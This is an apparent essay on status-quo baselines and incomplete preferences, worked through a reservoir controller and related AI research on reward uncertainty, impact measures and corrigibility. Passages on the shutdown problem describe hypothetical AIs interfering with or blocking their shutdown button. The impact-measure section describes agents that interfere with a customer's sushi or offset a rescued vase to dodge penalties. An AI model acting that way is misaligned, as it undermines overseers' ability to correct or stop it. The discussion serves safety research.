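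The records designers use must include the harms of not acting. A list of collisions leaves out the ambulance stuck behind a stopped taxi, and a list of bad answers leaves out the people an assistant should have helped but didn't. If designers count only the harms of action, inaction will look good in almost any setting.

If the people a default affects can express a view, designers can compare the default with what those people choose when they have to decide. In an online experiment on organ donation that Lichtenberg describes, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found that 79% of people agreed to be donors when they had to choose. When donating was the default, 82% remained donors, and when not donating was the default, only 42% signed up. On this evidence, the default of donating comes closer to what people choose for themselves. The comparison is less informative if people had no settled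 preference before they had to answer, as Sunstein and Thaler think is often true of retirement savings.

If inaction gives a bad result, designers can sometimes change what inaction does instead of making the agent act more. If engineers fitted the reservoir with a gate that stays where it is when the signal stops, sending no command would have nearly the same effect as K, at least for a few days. P would then no longer dominate inaction, and a controller that lost contact with the board could safely do nothing for a while.

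## How the choice of baseline changes the outcome

Changing only the baseline against which the controller compares its options can change its default action, even if the gate, the options and the scores stay the same. If the controller follows the inertia rule, it leaves its baseline only for an option that dominates it.

With the same values and the same five options, the controller chooses differently depending on the baseline. If the baseline is the present release (K), the controller keeps K, and the river scores 5. If the baseline is sending no command (N), the controller moves to the scheduled closure (P), and the river scores 3. If the baseline is holding the lake at today's level (L), the controller moves to the timed releases (Q), and the river scores 9. A reasonable person might mean any of these three baselines by "doing nothing".

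Whoever sets the baseline can obtain any undominated option by making it the baseline. The controller leaves the baseline only for an option that dominates it, and none does, so it stays there. The person setting the baseline can't obtain a dominated option, as long as the controller keeps switching until nothing dominates its choice. They can therefore choose among exactly the options that the controller's values leave open, even if the baseline doesn't move after each decision.

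The baseline's influence is easy to miss because choosing one can look like an engineering decision. A lobbyist for the farms can get the controller to choose P by persuading the designers that "doing nothing" means sending no command, without arguing that crops matter more than fish. A baseline can also override a second criterion. When the second gate made R (6 for the river, 7 for the farms) and T (8 and 6) available, the controller moved from K to T under Masatlioglu and Ok's rule, because T has a higher sum than R. If R had been the baseline, the controller would have kept R, because T is worse for the farms.

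### Inertia as worst-case caution

The inertia rule can look like plain loyalty to whatever is in place. But the same behavior follows if the controller is cautious and measures every option from its baseline, b. For each option a, it finds the admissible value function u on which the change from b is worst. It then chooses the option whose worst change is best, which means that it

maximizes, over the options a, the minimum over u of u(a) − u(b).

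| Option | Worst change from K | Worst change from N | Worst change from L |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| N | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| L | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| P | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| Q | −2 | −5 | 1 |

The table uses only the two original scores. Weighted averages wouldn't alter it, because an average of two changes is never lower than the smaller one.

The baseline scores zero against itself. Another option scores above zero only if every admissible value function ranks it strictly above the baseline. If no option does, zero is the best worst case available, and the controller can keep the baseline. Ortoleva described the same behavior in an agent with many probability distributions. This method matches the inertia rule except when there are ties. An option that scored 5 for the river and 7 for the farms would dominate K, but its worst change from K would be 0, the same as K's. The controller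 should break such ties in favor of the dominating option.

The formula doesn't need a common unit for river life and farm supply to decide whether to keep the baseline. Marking farm supply out of twenty doubles every change in farm supply but doesn't turn gains into losses or losses into gains, so the worst change keeps the same sign. Units matter when several options improve on the baseline. Compared with K, R gains 1 for the river and 2 for the farms, while T gains 3 and 1, so both have a worst change of 1. If we mark farm supply out of twenty, T's worst change rises to 2 and the controller takes T. If we mark river life out of twenty instead, R's worst change rises to 2 and the controller takes R.

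Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, apply this formula to an organization that has a strategy in use and an imperfect model of how a new one would turn out. The uncertainty is about consequences rather than values, but the reasoning is the same. The current strategy scores zero, so a strategy chosen with the formula is never worse than the current one, provided the truth is among the possibilities the formula covers.

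They also prove that a lottery can improve on the baseline when no single option does. In their example, one action gains 1 in the first of two possible worlds and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. The worst change from either action is 0, but a coin toss between them has an expected gain of one-half in both worlds. At the reservoir, the coin toss between P and Q likewise improves on K by an expected 1 point on each score. But each of the three baselines would still lead to a different choice, because a controller that may randomize would choose P if its baseline were N and Q if its baseline were L.

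### The zero that nobody chose

Applying worst-case caution to the raw scores does not avoid the choice of a baseline, because adding a constant to one set of scores can change which option is chosen. With the original scores, the controller chooses K, as it does under the cautious second criterion. Adding 4 points to every option's farm score changes no comparison between options, so K, P and Q are still undominated and incomparable. But K now scores 5 for the river and 9 for the farm, while Q scores 9 and 7. Q's lowest score is the highest of the three, so the controller chooses Q. If we had added the 4 points to the river scores, it would have chosen P.

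The raw rule implicitly uses a baseline, an imaginary option that scores zero for both the river and the farms. Adding 4 to every real option's farm score has the same effect as lowering the imaginary option's farm score by 4. Subtracting u(b) removes this effect because any constant added to u appears in both u(a) and u(b) and cancels out. With K as the baseline, the controller keeps K however many points anyone adds to every option's farm score.

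The raw rule originally gave the same result as measuring from baseline K only because K scores 5 on both measures, so subtracting its scores takes the same amount from each. Petrik and colleagues similarly prove that if an organization knows exactly how its current strategy performs, measuring from that strategy doesn't change which one the worst-case rule selects. The baseline matters when its score differs across the value functions or possible worlds.

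Some scales have a natural zero, such as no fish or no water in the canal. If these zeros are the baselines, the raw rule treats a river without fish as exactly as bad as a farm without water, and nothing in the controller's values supports that.

### Robots that plan for the worst

AI researchers met this problem while trying to make robots cautious about badly written objectives. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behavior. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her training maps contained none, so a reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same behavior on them as the one she wrote. The robot therefore treats the two as about equally likely to be what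 she meant. It ends up with many candidate reward functions that disagree about lava and put different weights on the features of a path, such as the kinds of ground it crosses.

The robot chooses the path with the highest worst-case score across the candidates. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how this can go wrong with two actions. They shift all the feature values so that the second action has zeros throughout, which makes every candidate give it a score of zero. Unless every candidate prefers the first action, the first action's worst score is no higher than zero, and the robot always takes the second. A robot that maximized its expected reward would choose the same action before and after the shift. Because the zeros in such an encoding are usually arbitrary, they call this behavior clearly undesirable and conclude that "Rewards need a reference point."

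In this example the robot follows the inertia rule, with the second action as its baseline. Bewley would not object to that in itself. The problem is that a programmer unknowingly chose the baseline by deciding where to put the zeros.

The appendix tries three reference points. One is the robot's initial state, which gets a score of zero from every candidate. A robot whose candidates disagree widely will then stay where it is, or try to. Another is the training feature counts, meaning the average features of the paths the robot would have taken by following Alice's reward function on the training maps. With this baseline, a robot in doubt tries to behave as it would have in training. The last is a normalizing constant, which is a different number for each candidate:

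c(w) = log ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ.

Here φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, w is the vector of the candidate's weights, and the integral runs over all possible paths. The constant is large for a candidate that assigns high rewards somewhere on the map, so subtracting it roughly corrects for how much reward was available.

The normalizing constant depends on which paths are possible and doesn't correspond to anything the robot could do. It behaves much like the best score available under each candidate reward function, because the highest scores dominate a sum of exponentials. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the best score itself, so it penalizes a plan under a reward function only if another plan would do better under that function.

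At the reservoir, the best river score and the best farm score are both 9. K falls 4 short on each, while P and Q each fall 6 short on one of them, so the controller chooses K. If a fault then prevents the gate from closing, P and N are no longer available, and the best remaining farm score is K's 5. K still falls 4 short for the river, but Q now falls only 2 short for the farms, so the controller switches to Q. Using the normalizing constant leads to the same two choices. The controller switches even though K and Q haven't changed and it wasn't going to choose P or N. A fixed baseline avoids this reversal because removing other options doesn't affect how K and Q compare with it.

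Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the three reference points on grid maps before running their main experiment, and the training feature counts did best. They think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps. Only 5% of the test cells were lava, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones from training. They expect the right choice to be "situational". That seems correct, because a robot can't fall back on familiar behavior where none of it is possible.

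The comparison is also small and uses a toy problem. The biggest difference came from another design decision, which was whether the robot looked for the worst candidate separately at each step or once for the whole path. The main experiment counted how often the robot entered lava but did not measure what it missed by being careful. The paper acknowledges that its robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

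### Later systems

Liampas (2023) built on this method in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* and mentions baseline features as one way to make a robot cautious, but the robots in the experiments used either the lowest raw reward in each state or the average reward minus a penalty for variance. The variance penalty is also sensitive to the choice of zero. If the controller subtracts the variance of an option's two scores from their average, it chooses K, but after we add 4 to every farm score, it chooses Q.

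The level of a score is even less certain when a system learns from comparisons. A person's preference for one answer over another shows which should score higher, but not what either score should be. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that preferences between whole courses of action likewise identify rewards only through their differences.

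The choice of baseline also affects the reward models that developers use to train language models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined five such models to limit the damage from any one model's errors. A reward model fits its data equally well if the same constant is added to its scores for all answers to a prompt. This constant could differ between models, which would make the lowest or the median of the five scores meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small penalty in training that pushed the two scores in each compared pair toward a sum of zero, in effect making the midpoint between the two answers the baseline. The combined models were harder to exploit than single ones, but errors that all five shared remained. Taking the lowest score worked less well than other ways of combining them.

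*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) handles the missing reward level by subtracting the average reward of a reference behavior before looking for the worst case. It recommends using behavior already in the data as the reference. Under the paper's assumptions, the system will then very probably do at least as well as that behavior.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, show that a baseline can change a robot's route. They gave a robot one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells, in which the demonstrator crossed only white cells. The rewards for both colors were unknown to the robot, so the researchers drew 2,000 reward functions consistent with the demonstration and had the robot plan for the worst 5% of cases.

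Using raw rewards, the robot took a shortcut through a red cell. White cells might also have low rewards, so a short route limited the possible loss. When the robot measured its rewards against the demonstrator's, low rewards in white cells mattered less because the demonstrator had also received them. Red cells were now the main risk, so the robot went around them. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), explains that a robot with this baseline imitates the demonstrator where it is uncertain about the rewards and can do better than the demonstrator where it is confident.

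### What could justify a baseline

These systems need a baseline for technical reasons, but those reasons won't satisfy a farmer who loses water because of one. The farmer might instead appeal to an entitlement. Suppose a contract guarantees the farms a score of at least 5, and the law guarantees the river at least 3. The baseline is then 3 for the river and 5 for the farms. No option has those scores, but the formula still works. K is 2 points better than the baseline for the river and equal for the farms, while P is equal for the river and 4 points better for the farms. Rights rule out N, L and Q, which each break one of the guarantees, but don't decide between K and P.

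Rights also affect how much a loss counts. Mandler's *Introduction* observes that people consistently give much more weight to a small worsening of the environment than to an equally small improvement. Suppose the river's neighbors would pay at most $2 million to raise its score by a point and would want at least $6 million to accept a point less, while each point costs the farms $4 million. Raising the score fails a cost-benefit test because it costs $4 million and is worth only $2 million to the neighbors, and lowering it fails because the $4 million saved is less than the $6 million they would need. The present level therefore passes. If the figures are the same at other levels, any of those would pass too if it were the present level, just as the controller keeps any undominated option that someone makes the baseline.

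Mandler says that practical economists handle incomplete values by using the smallest valuations people report, which biases their advice against public goods. At $2 million a point, draining the river looks cheap. The choice between $2 million and $6 million depends partly on whether the neighbors have a right to the water or would have to buy it, which the cost-benefit test can't determine.

A baseline that the farmers and the river's defenders have both accepted is harder for either side to dispute when the controller applies it. But once both sides know the options, agreeing on a baseline is as hard as agreeing on the outcome, because the farmers will insist on N or P and the river's defenders on L or Q. Agreement is easier before anyone knows which options will come up, and fairer because neither side can tell which baseline will favor it. Agreements can also expire, as the Colorado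 River guidelines did.

Another possible baseline is what would have happened anyway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, count an AI agent's performance as detrimental if it is worse than people could expect if nobody had deployed the agent. Researchers who penalize side effects use similar baselines to limit how much an agent changes, whereas Marklund and colleagues use theirs to judge how well it did. Like Shah and colleagues, they think the world reflects what people want partly because people have already improved it. They also expect people to keep improving it, and note that evolution has fitted some human desires, such as the desire for oxygen, to the world.

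Marklund and colleagues give the example of a 48-by-48 grid on which people gradually move toward the state they like best. The baseline is worth about 7.8, compared with 0 for a course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences. About 4.1 of this comes from the starting state and 3.7 from later improvements, so a baseline that froze the starting state would leave out almost half of the value. These numbers depend on the assumption that human activity makes things better. The researchers accept that the baseline could have a negative value if people started in a bad state and made it worse, though they consider such cases contrived.

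A less contrived assumption is that events were going well for some people and badly for others. If the keeper who would have worked the gate by hand answered to the farmers, the river might have scored 3 and the farms 7. With that baseline, the cautious controller chooses P. If the keeper answered to an angling club and the scores were reversed, it chooses Q. Marklund and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using the preferences of a single designer, who is uncertain about them but could in principle write them down. When several value functions are admissible, the same action can be harmful on one and beneficial on another.

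The results of past practice are easier to predict than those of a new strategy because, as Petrik and colleagues point out, an organization's data often come from running its current strategy. But a familiar practice can still be bad. Mandler defends inertia for individuals but doesn't think governments have to accept the arbitrary programs they inherit. Mandler proposes compensating people so that they can still make the trades they made before a reform, which would leave them without a credible objection to it. For the farms, this would mean letting each farmer buy as much water as last year on the same terms, rather than keeping last year's release. This baseline would protect the farmers while still letting the controller change how it runs the gate.

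### When one baseline has better support than another

A baseline is evidence of what people want only if it would have been different had they wanted different things. Without a signal, the gate drifts shut because of how its motor works, and it would do so even if everyone in the valley cared only about fish, so N is no evidence of what anyone wants. K is some evidence if an official set the present release after hearing from both sides, and much weaker evidence if nobody has reviewed it for thirty years.

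If the designers fixed the baseline before they knew the options, they can't have chosen it to produce a particular result. But if they settled on N after P was already on the list, the river's defenders have good reason to ask whether they chose N to get P.

Designers can also apply the rule from every serious candidate baseline and compare the results. If the candidates were K and last year's average, with scores of 4 and 4, both would lead to K, and nobody would need to argue about which is right. But K, N and L lead to three different options, so designers who reported only one of these results would be hiding a choice. Even if they drop N because it reflects only the motor, they must still choose between K, which keeps the present release, and L, which leads to Q. The water board has a better claim than the designers to make that choice, because the choice determines whether the river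 scores 5 or 9.

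## What happens over a series of choices

Even if everyone accepts the baseline, it determines only where the controller starts. Over a season, engineers will propose one change after another. Under the inertia rule, each change the controller accepts becomes the baseline for the next proposal. The order of the proposals can therefore affect the result, and the controller can refuse two changes separately that it would have accepted together.

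### The order of the proposals

Suppose the gate jams half open and wastes water, so the present course scores 2 for the river and 2 for the farms. All five original options dominate it. If the engineers get the scheduled closure (P) ready first, the controller accepts it and later turns down the timed releases (Q), which are worse for the farms. If they get Q ready first, the controller accepts Q and later turns down P. Its values and options are the same in both cases, but the river scores 3 if P is ready first and 9 if Q is.

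| First proposal | Later proposal the controller accepts | Final option |
|---|---|---|
| K, the release before the jam | None | K |
| N, no command | P | P |
| L, holding the lake level | Q | Q |
| P, scheduled closure | None | P |
| Q, timed releases | None | Q |

If each proposal comes once, in random order, the controller ends with P two times in five, Q two times in five and K one time in five. Even a poor proposal like N can affect the result. Once the controller has accepted N, only P is an improvement, so it will switch to P but turn down K and Q. A lobbyist for the farms who can't get P ready first could therefore propose N to block K and Q until P arrives.

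This is consistent with Mandler's protective argument, because K, P and Q are all undominated and the controller never ends with an option worse than another that the engineers proposed. But whoever sets the order can obtain any of the three, just as whoever sets the baseline can. The controller could prevent this by waiting until every proposal was ready and comparing them all with the jammed gate. It would still need a way to choose among K, P and Q, and the gate would waste water while the controller waited.

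### Gains that piecemeal decisions miss

Now suppose the gate works and K is in place, with scores of 5 and 5. One proposal is to release extra water when the fish spawn, which adds 3 points for the river and takes 1 from the farms. Another is to fill the lake earlier in the autumn, which adds 3 points for the farms and takes 1 from the river. Each change makes one score worse, so the inertia rule blocks both. Together they would have added 2 points to each score, raising them to 7 and 7, which dominates K.

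Mandler's proof that inertia protects an agent assumed that the agent gets the same offers whatever it holds. That assumption fails here because the second change leads to 7 and 7 if the controller accepted the first, but to 4 and 8 if it refused. In 2005 Mandler found that keeping what the agent already holds is safe in simple settings but not in more complex ones, where the agent can miss improvements that take several trades to reach.

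Picking at random does better in this example. A controller that tosses a coin to decide on each change accepts both changes a quarter of the time and reaches 7 and 7. Otherwise it ends with K, with 8 and 4, or with 4 and 8, and K dominates none of these. A controller that gives the two scores fixed, equal weights does better still. Each change raises its average by 1 point, so it accepts both, even if it has no information that a second proposal is coming. Any fixed weight on river life between one-quarter and three-quarters gives the same result.

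The inertia rule can also reach that outcome if the controller compares whole plans. Its four plans are to accept both changes, only the first, only the second, or neither. Accepting both is the only plan that dominates K, so the controller should adopt it. But after the first change the scores are 8 and 4, and the second would lower the river's score by a point. If the controller treats its new position as the status quo, it will refuse the second change, and the farms will have lost a point for nothing. To avoid this, the controller has to stick to its plan or keep K as its baseline until both changes are complete.

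If the second proposal might never come, accepting the first is a gamble. Let q be the chance that the second comes, and suppose the controller would then accept it. Accepting the first proposal has an expected score of 8 − q for the river and 4 + 3q for the farms. This gamble dominates K when q is at least one-third, provided that averaging the scores is meaningful.

### The pressure toward complete preferences

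The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell think that losses like these would push a capable agent toward complete preferences. They picture an agent with incomplete preferences as several agents, each able to veto any change. At the reservoir, one would care only about the river and the other only about the farms. Without an agreement, each would block the other's proposal. Both would gain from a contract in which each lets the other's change through. After enough such contracts, they would behave like a single agent with a fixed rate of exchange between river life and farm supply.

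A mathematical result supports this prediction. If the controller can choose lotteries over its plans and its scores can be averaged, then any plan that no other plan or lottery dominates is best, or tied for best, on some weighted average of the two scores. An observer could therefore find a single weight that explains the controller's whole plan, whichever undominated plan it follows.

Wentworth (2023), in *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, makes the argument without dividing the agent into parts. The example is an AI whose designers want it to do useful work without trying to control whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Suppose nobody presses the button in outcomes A1 and A2, someone presses it in outcome B, and the AI prefers A2 to A1. The AI should spend resources to get A2 instead of A1, but not to move between B and either of them. By the small improvement argument, its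 preferences must therefore be incomplete.

Suppose the chances are 40% for A1, 10% for A2 and 50% for B. The AI could commit itself to causing a button press in 30% of cases, which changes the outcome from A1 to B, and to preventing one in another 30%, which changes the outcome from B to A2. The chances then become 10% for A1 and 40% for A2, with B still at 50%. This is an improvement by the AI's own incomplete preferences, but the AI has interfered with the button in 60% of cases. Sami Petersen, who works on the same problem, calls this kind of completion "trammelling".

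### Remembering what you turned down

Philosophers have long used money pumps to argue for complete preferences. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield turn the swap sequence that left the controller with a spoiled version of K into a cycle. Each time round, the agent pays ten cents and ends up with the option it started with. They don't try to solve the problem, but they suggest that the agent might escape the cycle by sticking to a plan or by taking its past choices into account.

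Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that the agent's preferences never force it to make the losing trade. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Like the precedent rule, this policy keeps the controller from accepting the spoiled K in May after giving up K for P in April.

Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy makes the agent take C, which goes against its preferences if C is worse than B. But then C is also worse than A by transitivity, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A and never faced it.

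Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that their argument applies only to a "myopic veto" rule, which judges each change by itself and lets any value function block it. An agent with incomplete preferences can use a different rule. This is a good defense of incomplete preferences, but not of the inertia rule, which is a myopic veto when the controller applies it to one proposal at a time. Wentworth accepts that other rules exist but doubts that changing the rule is enough, because the agent's behavior might still reveal complete preferences even if its designers gave it incomplete ones.

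### Planning ahead

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality for an agent that plans. At each step, the agent rules out any available plan that is worse than another available plan. It may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't worse than one available earlier.

If the controller knows that both changes are coming, this rule lets it aim for 7 and 7, for 8 and 4, or for 4 and 8. It can't aim to keep K, because accepting both changes would be better. If it refuses the first change, it must accept the second, since ending with K would leave it worse off than a plan that was available earlier. Petersen's rule therefore forbids refusing both changes, which is what the inertia rule does here.

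Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never ends up with a plan worse than another it could have followed from the start. The agent's preferences needn't be transitive, but they can't contain a cycle that includes a strict preference. The proof also assumes that these preferences stay the same and that the agent knows which choices and chance events might lie ahead. If the agent reconsiders its available plans at each step, the proof further assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This last assumption isn't needed if the agent works backward from its predicted later choices.

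The results are weaker when the agent meets possibilities it had never considered. If the controller doesn't know about the second proposal, it may refuse the first and keep K, missing 7 and 7. Petersen attributes such losses to the agent's lack of awareness and notes that agents with complete preferences can suffer them too. In this example, though, the controller with equal weights would have accepted both changes without foresight. A designer therefore has a practical reason to use a fixed rate of exchange, since it can partly make up for not knowing what is coming.

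Petersen also gives a limit on how far unforeseen options can complete an agent's preferences. Suppose there are no chance events, and we can sort all the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but no two from different classes. Then the agent can still pick freely among at least as many options as there are classes. The reservoir problem doesn't allow such a sorting once we include the jammed gate, because the controller can compare both P and Q with the jammed gate but can't compare P with Q. Most problems with two scores won't allow it either, because some option is usually worse than both of two incomparable options.

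### Does a plan amount to a preference?

Commenting on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences. On this view, Petersen has only moved the completion to the beginning, not prevented it. Petersen replies that an arbitrary pick doesn't make the other permissible plans worse, and gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it might have chosen the other, and might do so another day.

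How much the objection matters depends on why the designers wanted incomplete preferences. If the water board only wants to avoid waste, it may not mind a controller that acts for a season as if it had a fixed weight, as long as nobody mistakes that weight for the board's values. But the designers of a shutdown button need to know whether this particular AI will interfere with the button, and knowing that it could permissibly have picked another plan won't help them.

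In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Thornley agrees that agents that stick to their plans act as if they had completed their preferences, but thinks this needn't make them resist shutdown. Completion adds preferences between options where the agent had none, without reversing any existing strict preference. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) therefore wants the AI to prefer one action to another if the first does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one.

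In Thornley's example, an AI can leave the button alone or block it. Leaving it alone yields 1 if shutdown comes early and 3 if it comes late. Blocking it uses up resources and yields 0 or 2, but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%. An AI that maximized its expected total would block the button, because blocking averages 1.8 and leaving it alone averages 1.2. If we treat each shutdown time as a separate value function, leaving the button alone is better under both, by 1 to 0 and 3 to 2. Filling the gaps in the AI's preferences between early and late shutdowns wouldn't change that. However, as a commenter on Wentworth's post objects, an AI might be able to take control of the button without losing anything before the first possible shutdown.

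Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, maintains that rationality requires complete preferences, and that sticking to a plan doesn't get around this requirement. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. On this assumption, the controller's having turned down the original K is no reason to refuse the spoiled K in May, because the original is no longer available. If this is right, Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule both rely on an irrelevant fact about what the agent turned down earlier. Thornley replies that the question about AI is what advanced agents will do, not what rationality requires of them.

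### Simulated traders

The supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* reports simulations that compare rules with and without memory. Each simulated trader holds two goods, and each good has two scores between 0 and 1. The trader prefers one good to another only if the first dominates the second on these scores. In each of 50 rounds, the trader can exchange one of its goods, selected at random, for a new good with random scores.

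Each run pairs two traders that have the same preferences and get the same offers but follow different rules when their preferences don't settle a choice. One rule chooses at random. Another, the inertia rule (here called the status quo rule), declines the trade. The third, the precedent rule, makes its first picks at random. One trader's bundle dominates the other's if their goods can be matched up so that each good in the first bundle is at least as good as its match and at least one is better. Each comparison covers a million runs.

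| Rules compared, with perfect memory | First rule's bundle dominates | Second rule's bundle dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents and random choice | Often | Never |
| Status quo and random choice | Often | 0.24% of runs |
| Precedents and status quo | 0.34% of runs | Never |

The status quo rule can miss an improvement that takes more than one trade. Suppose a trader holds one good that scores 0.3 and 0.7 and another that scores 0.7 and 0.3. The trader can exchange the first good for one that scores 0.8 and 0.4, and then the second for one that scores 0.4 and 0.8. The status quo rule declines both trades because each would lower one of the scores. But a trader that accepts both trades ends up with a better version of each original good. Random choice can find the same improvement by luck, but it often loses what it has gained.

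A trader that follows the precedent rule can't end up with a bundle dominated by the other trader's, as long as its memory is perfect. Its choices never form a cycle, so we can give every good a single number that fits both its preferences and its precedents. In each of its two places, it finishes with the highest-numbered good it could have had there. The other trader had the same goods to choose from in each place, so its bundle can't have the higher total it would need to dominate.

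This guarantee no longer holds if the trader can forget precedents. When each precedent had a 1% chance of disappearing in each round, so that about 61% lasted 50 rounds, the status quo rule sometimes dominated the precedent rule and gained the advantage. At 10%, where half of the precedents were gone after about seven rounds, the status quo rule's advantage was much larger, and the precedent rule's lead over random choice shrank. A trader that has forgotten why it gave up a good may accept a worse version of it, as the controller did with the spoiled K. A trader following the status quo rule can't make this mistake, because the rule depends only on what the trader holds now.

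A gate controller can easily keep a complete log, so forgetting is less of a risk for it than for a person, unless its operators replace it or erase the log. The two rules can also be combined. A trader can decline every arbitrary trade and still treat its refusals as precedents. In further simulations, a trader that did this withstood forgetting better than one that chose at random when no precedent applied, while one that accepted every arbitrary trade did worse.

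The supplement also suggests storing precedents as an upper and a lower limit on the weight of one score. If the controller picked P over K, for example, it would record that the weight on river life is at most two-thirds. The controller then needs to store only two numbers. But this method treats an arbitrary pick as evidence about the weight, an inference that the client imagined by Gilboa and colleagues rejected.

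The percentages show how often one bundle dominated another, but not by how much, and they don't measure differences between incomparable bundles. They also can't be combined to compare two rules indirectly. According to the supplement, one rule may often dominate a second, and the second a third, even though the first never dominates the third.

The simulated market also suits the status quo rule better than many real settings do. Goods don't deteriorate while a trader waits, whereas the controller's gate drifts shut without a signal. Nobody chooses the order of the offers to steer the traders, and none of the traders plans ahead. Most importantly, each offer is for a fixed good, so accepting one trade never changes what the next one would bring. At the reservoir, the two changes to the release built on each other, and a controller that decided each one by coin toss reached a result that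 dominated K a quarter of the time. In the simulated market, random choice dominated the status quo rule in about one run in 400.

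## Choosing baselines in impact measures for AI agents

Each simulated trader compares an offer with what it already holds. Designers of AI agents have had to choose what their agents should compare each action with, and they learned the effects of different choices largely by trying them.

Suppose a robot earns points only for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot will break the vase to save a second. An impact measure discourages this by lowering the robot's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward at step t as

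r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and d measures how far the next state, sₜ₊₁, deviates from the baseline state, bₜ₊₁. The weight β determines how much the deviation matters. With a suitable weight, an agent will still break eggs to earn a large reward for making an omelette, but it won't break a vase to save a second.

### Three baselines

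Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent takes the null action for one step. Leaving chance aside, the main candidates are these:

| Baseline | Baseline state at step t | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The lake and river as the controller found them |
| Inaction | I applied t times to s₀ | The lake and river if the controller had never sent a signal |
| Stepwise inaction | I(sₜ₋₁) | What would follow from the last actual state if the controller skipped one signal |

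Inaction and stepwise inaction give the same baseline on the first step but differ once the agent has changed something. The reservoir gate starts to close under both.

### Interfering with changes the agent did not cause

The starting state is the simplest baseline, and it works well if nothing but the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time, to show how this baseline can fail when other things change too. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. But the sushi being eaten would be a deviation from the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take away the customer's food, a behavior researchers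 call interference.

The deviation measure in this test was relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent in state x is already in state y and 0 if it can never get there. In between, R shrinks by a discount factor γ for each step the trip takes. The deviation of state s from baseline b is then

d(s; b) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Relative reachability counts the states that the agent could have reached more easily from the baseline than from its current state. Breaking a hundred vases cuts off more states than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives both the maximum penalty.

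Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure, and scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 on the sushi test, since it had no particular reason to touch the dish. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, it scored 0, so the safety penalty caused the misbehavior. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

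These conditions favor a penalty, because the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that gave the best behavior by a score hidden from the agent. A designer worried about unforeseen side effects has no such score to use in choosing β.

### Saving a vase and then breaking it

The inaction baseline prevents interference but creates a different problem. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, where the agent never acts, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact.

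Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step of deviation and 18 steps remain after the rescue. If it leaves the vase safe, it ends with 50 − 18 = 32 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, it ends with 50 − 3 = 47. This is called offsetting. In the experiments, agents with discounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline offset the rescue and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

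The version of relative reachability with γ = 1 avoided the problem because it doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to reach a state. Since the agent could still break the vase later, rescuing it incurs no penalty. The agent then has no penalty to escape and leaves the vase alone. But this version also doesn't penalize any other change that the agent could undo.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, removed the incentive by updating the baseline as the agent acts. Under their stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the baseline is a safe vase. Krakovna and colleagues adopted the idea in a revised version of their paper, and all their measures then passed the vase test.

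Turner and colleagues also point out that each baseline suits a different kind of world. The starting state is a good baseline if someone has already arranged things well, inaction if natural processes will arrange them well, and stepwise inaction if people keep readjusting things in response to what the agent does.

### Attainable utility preservation

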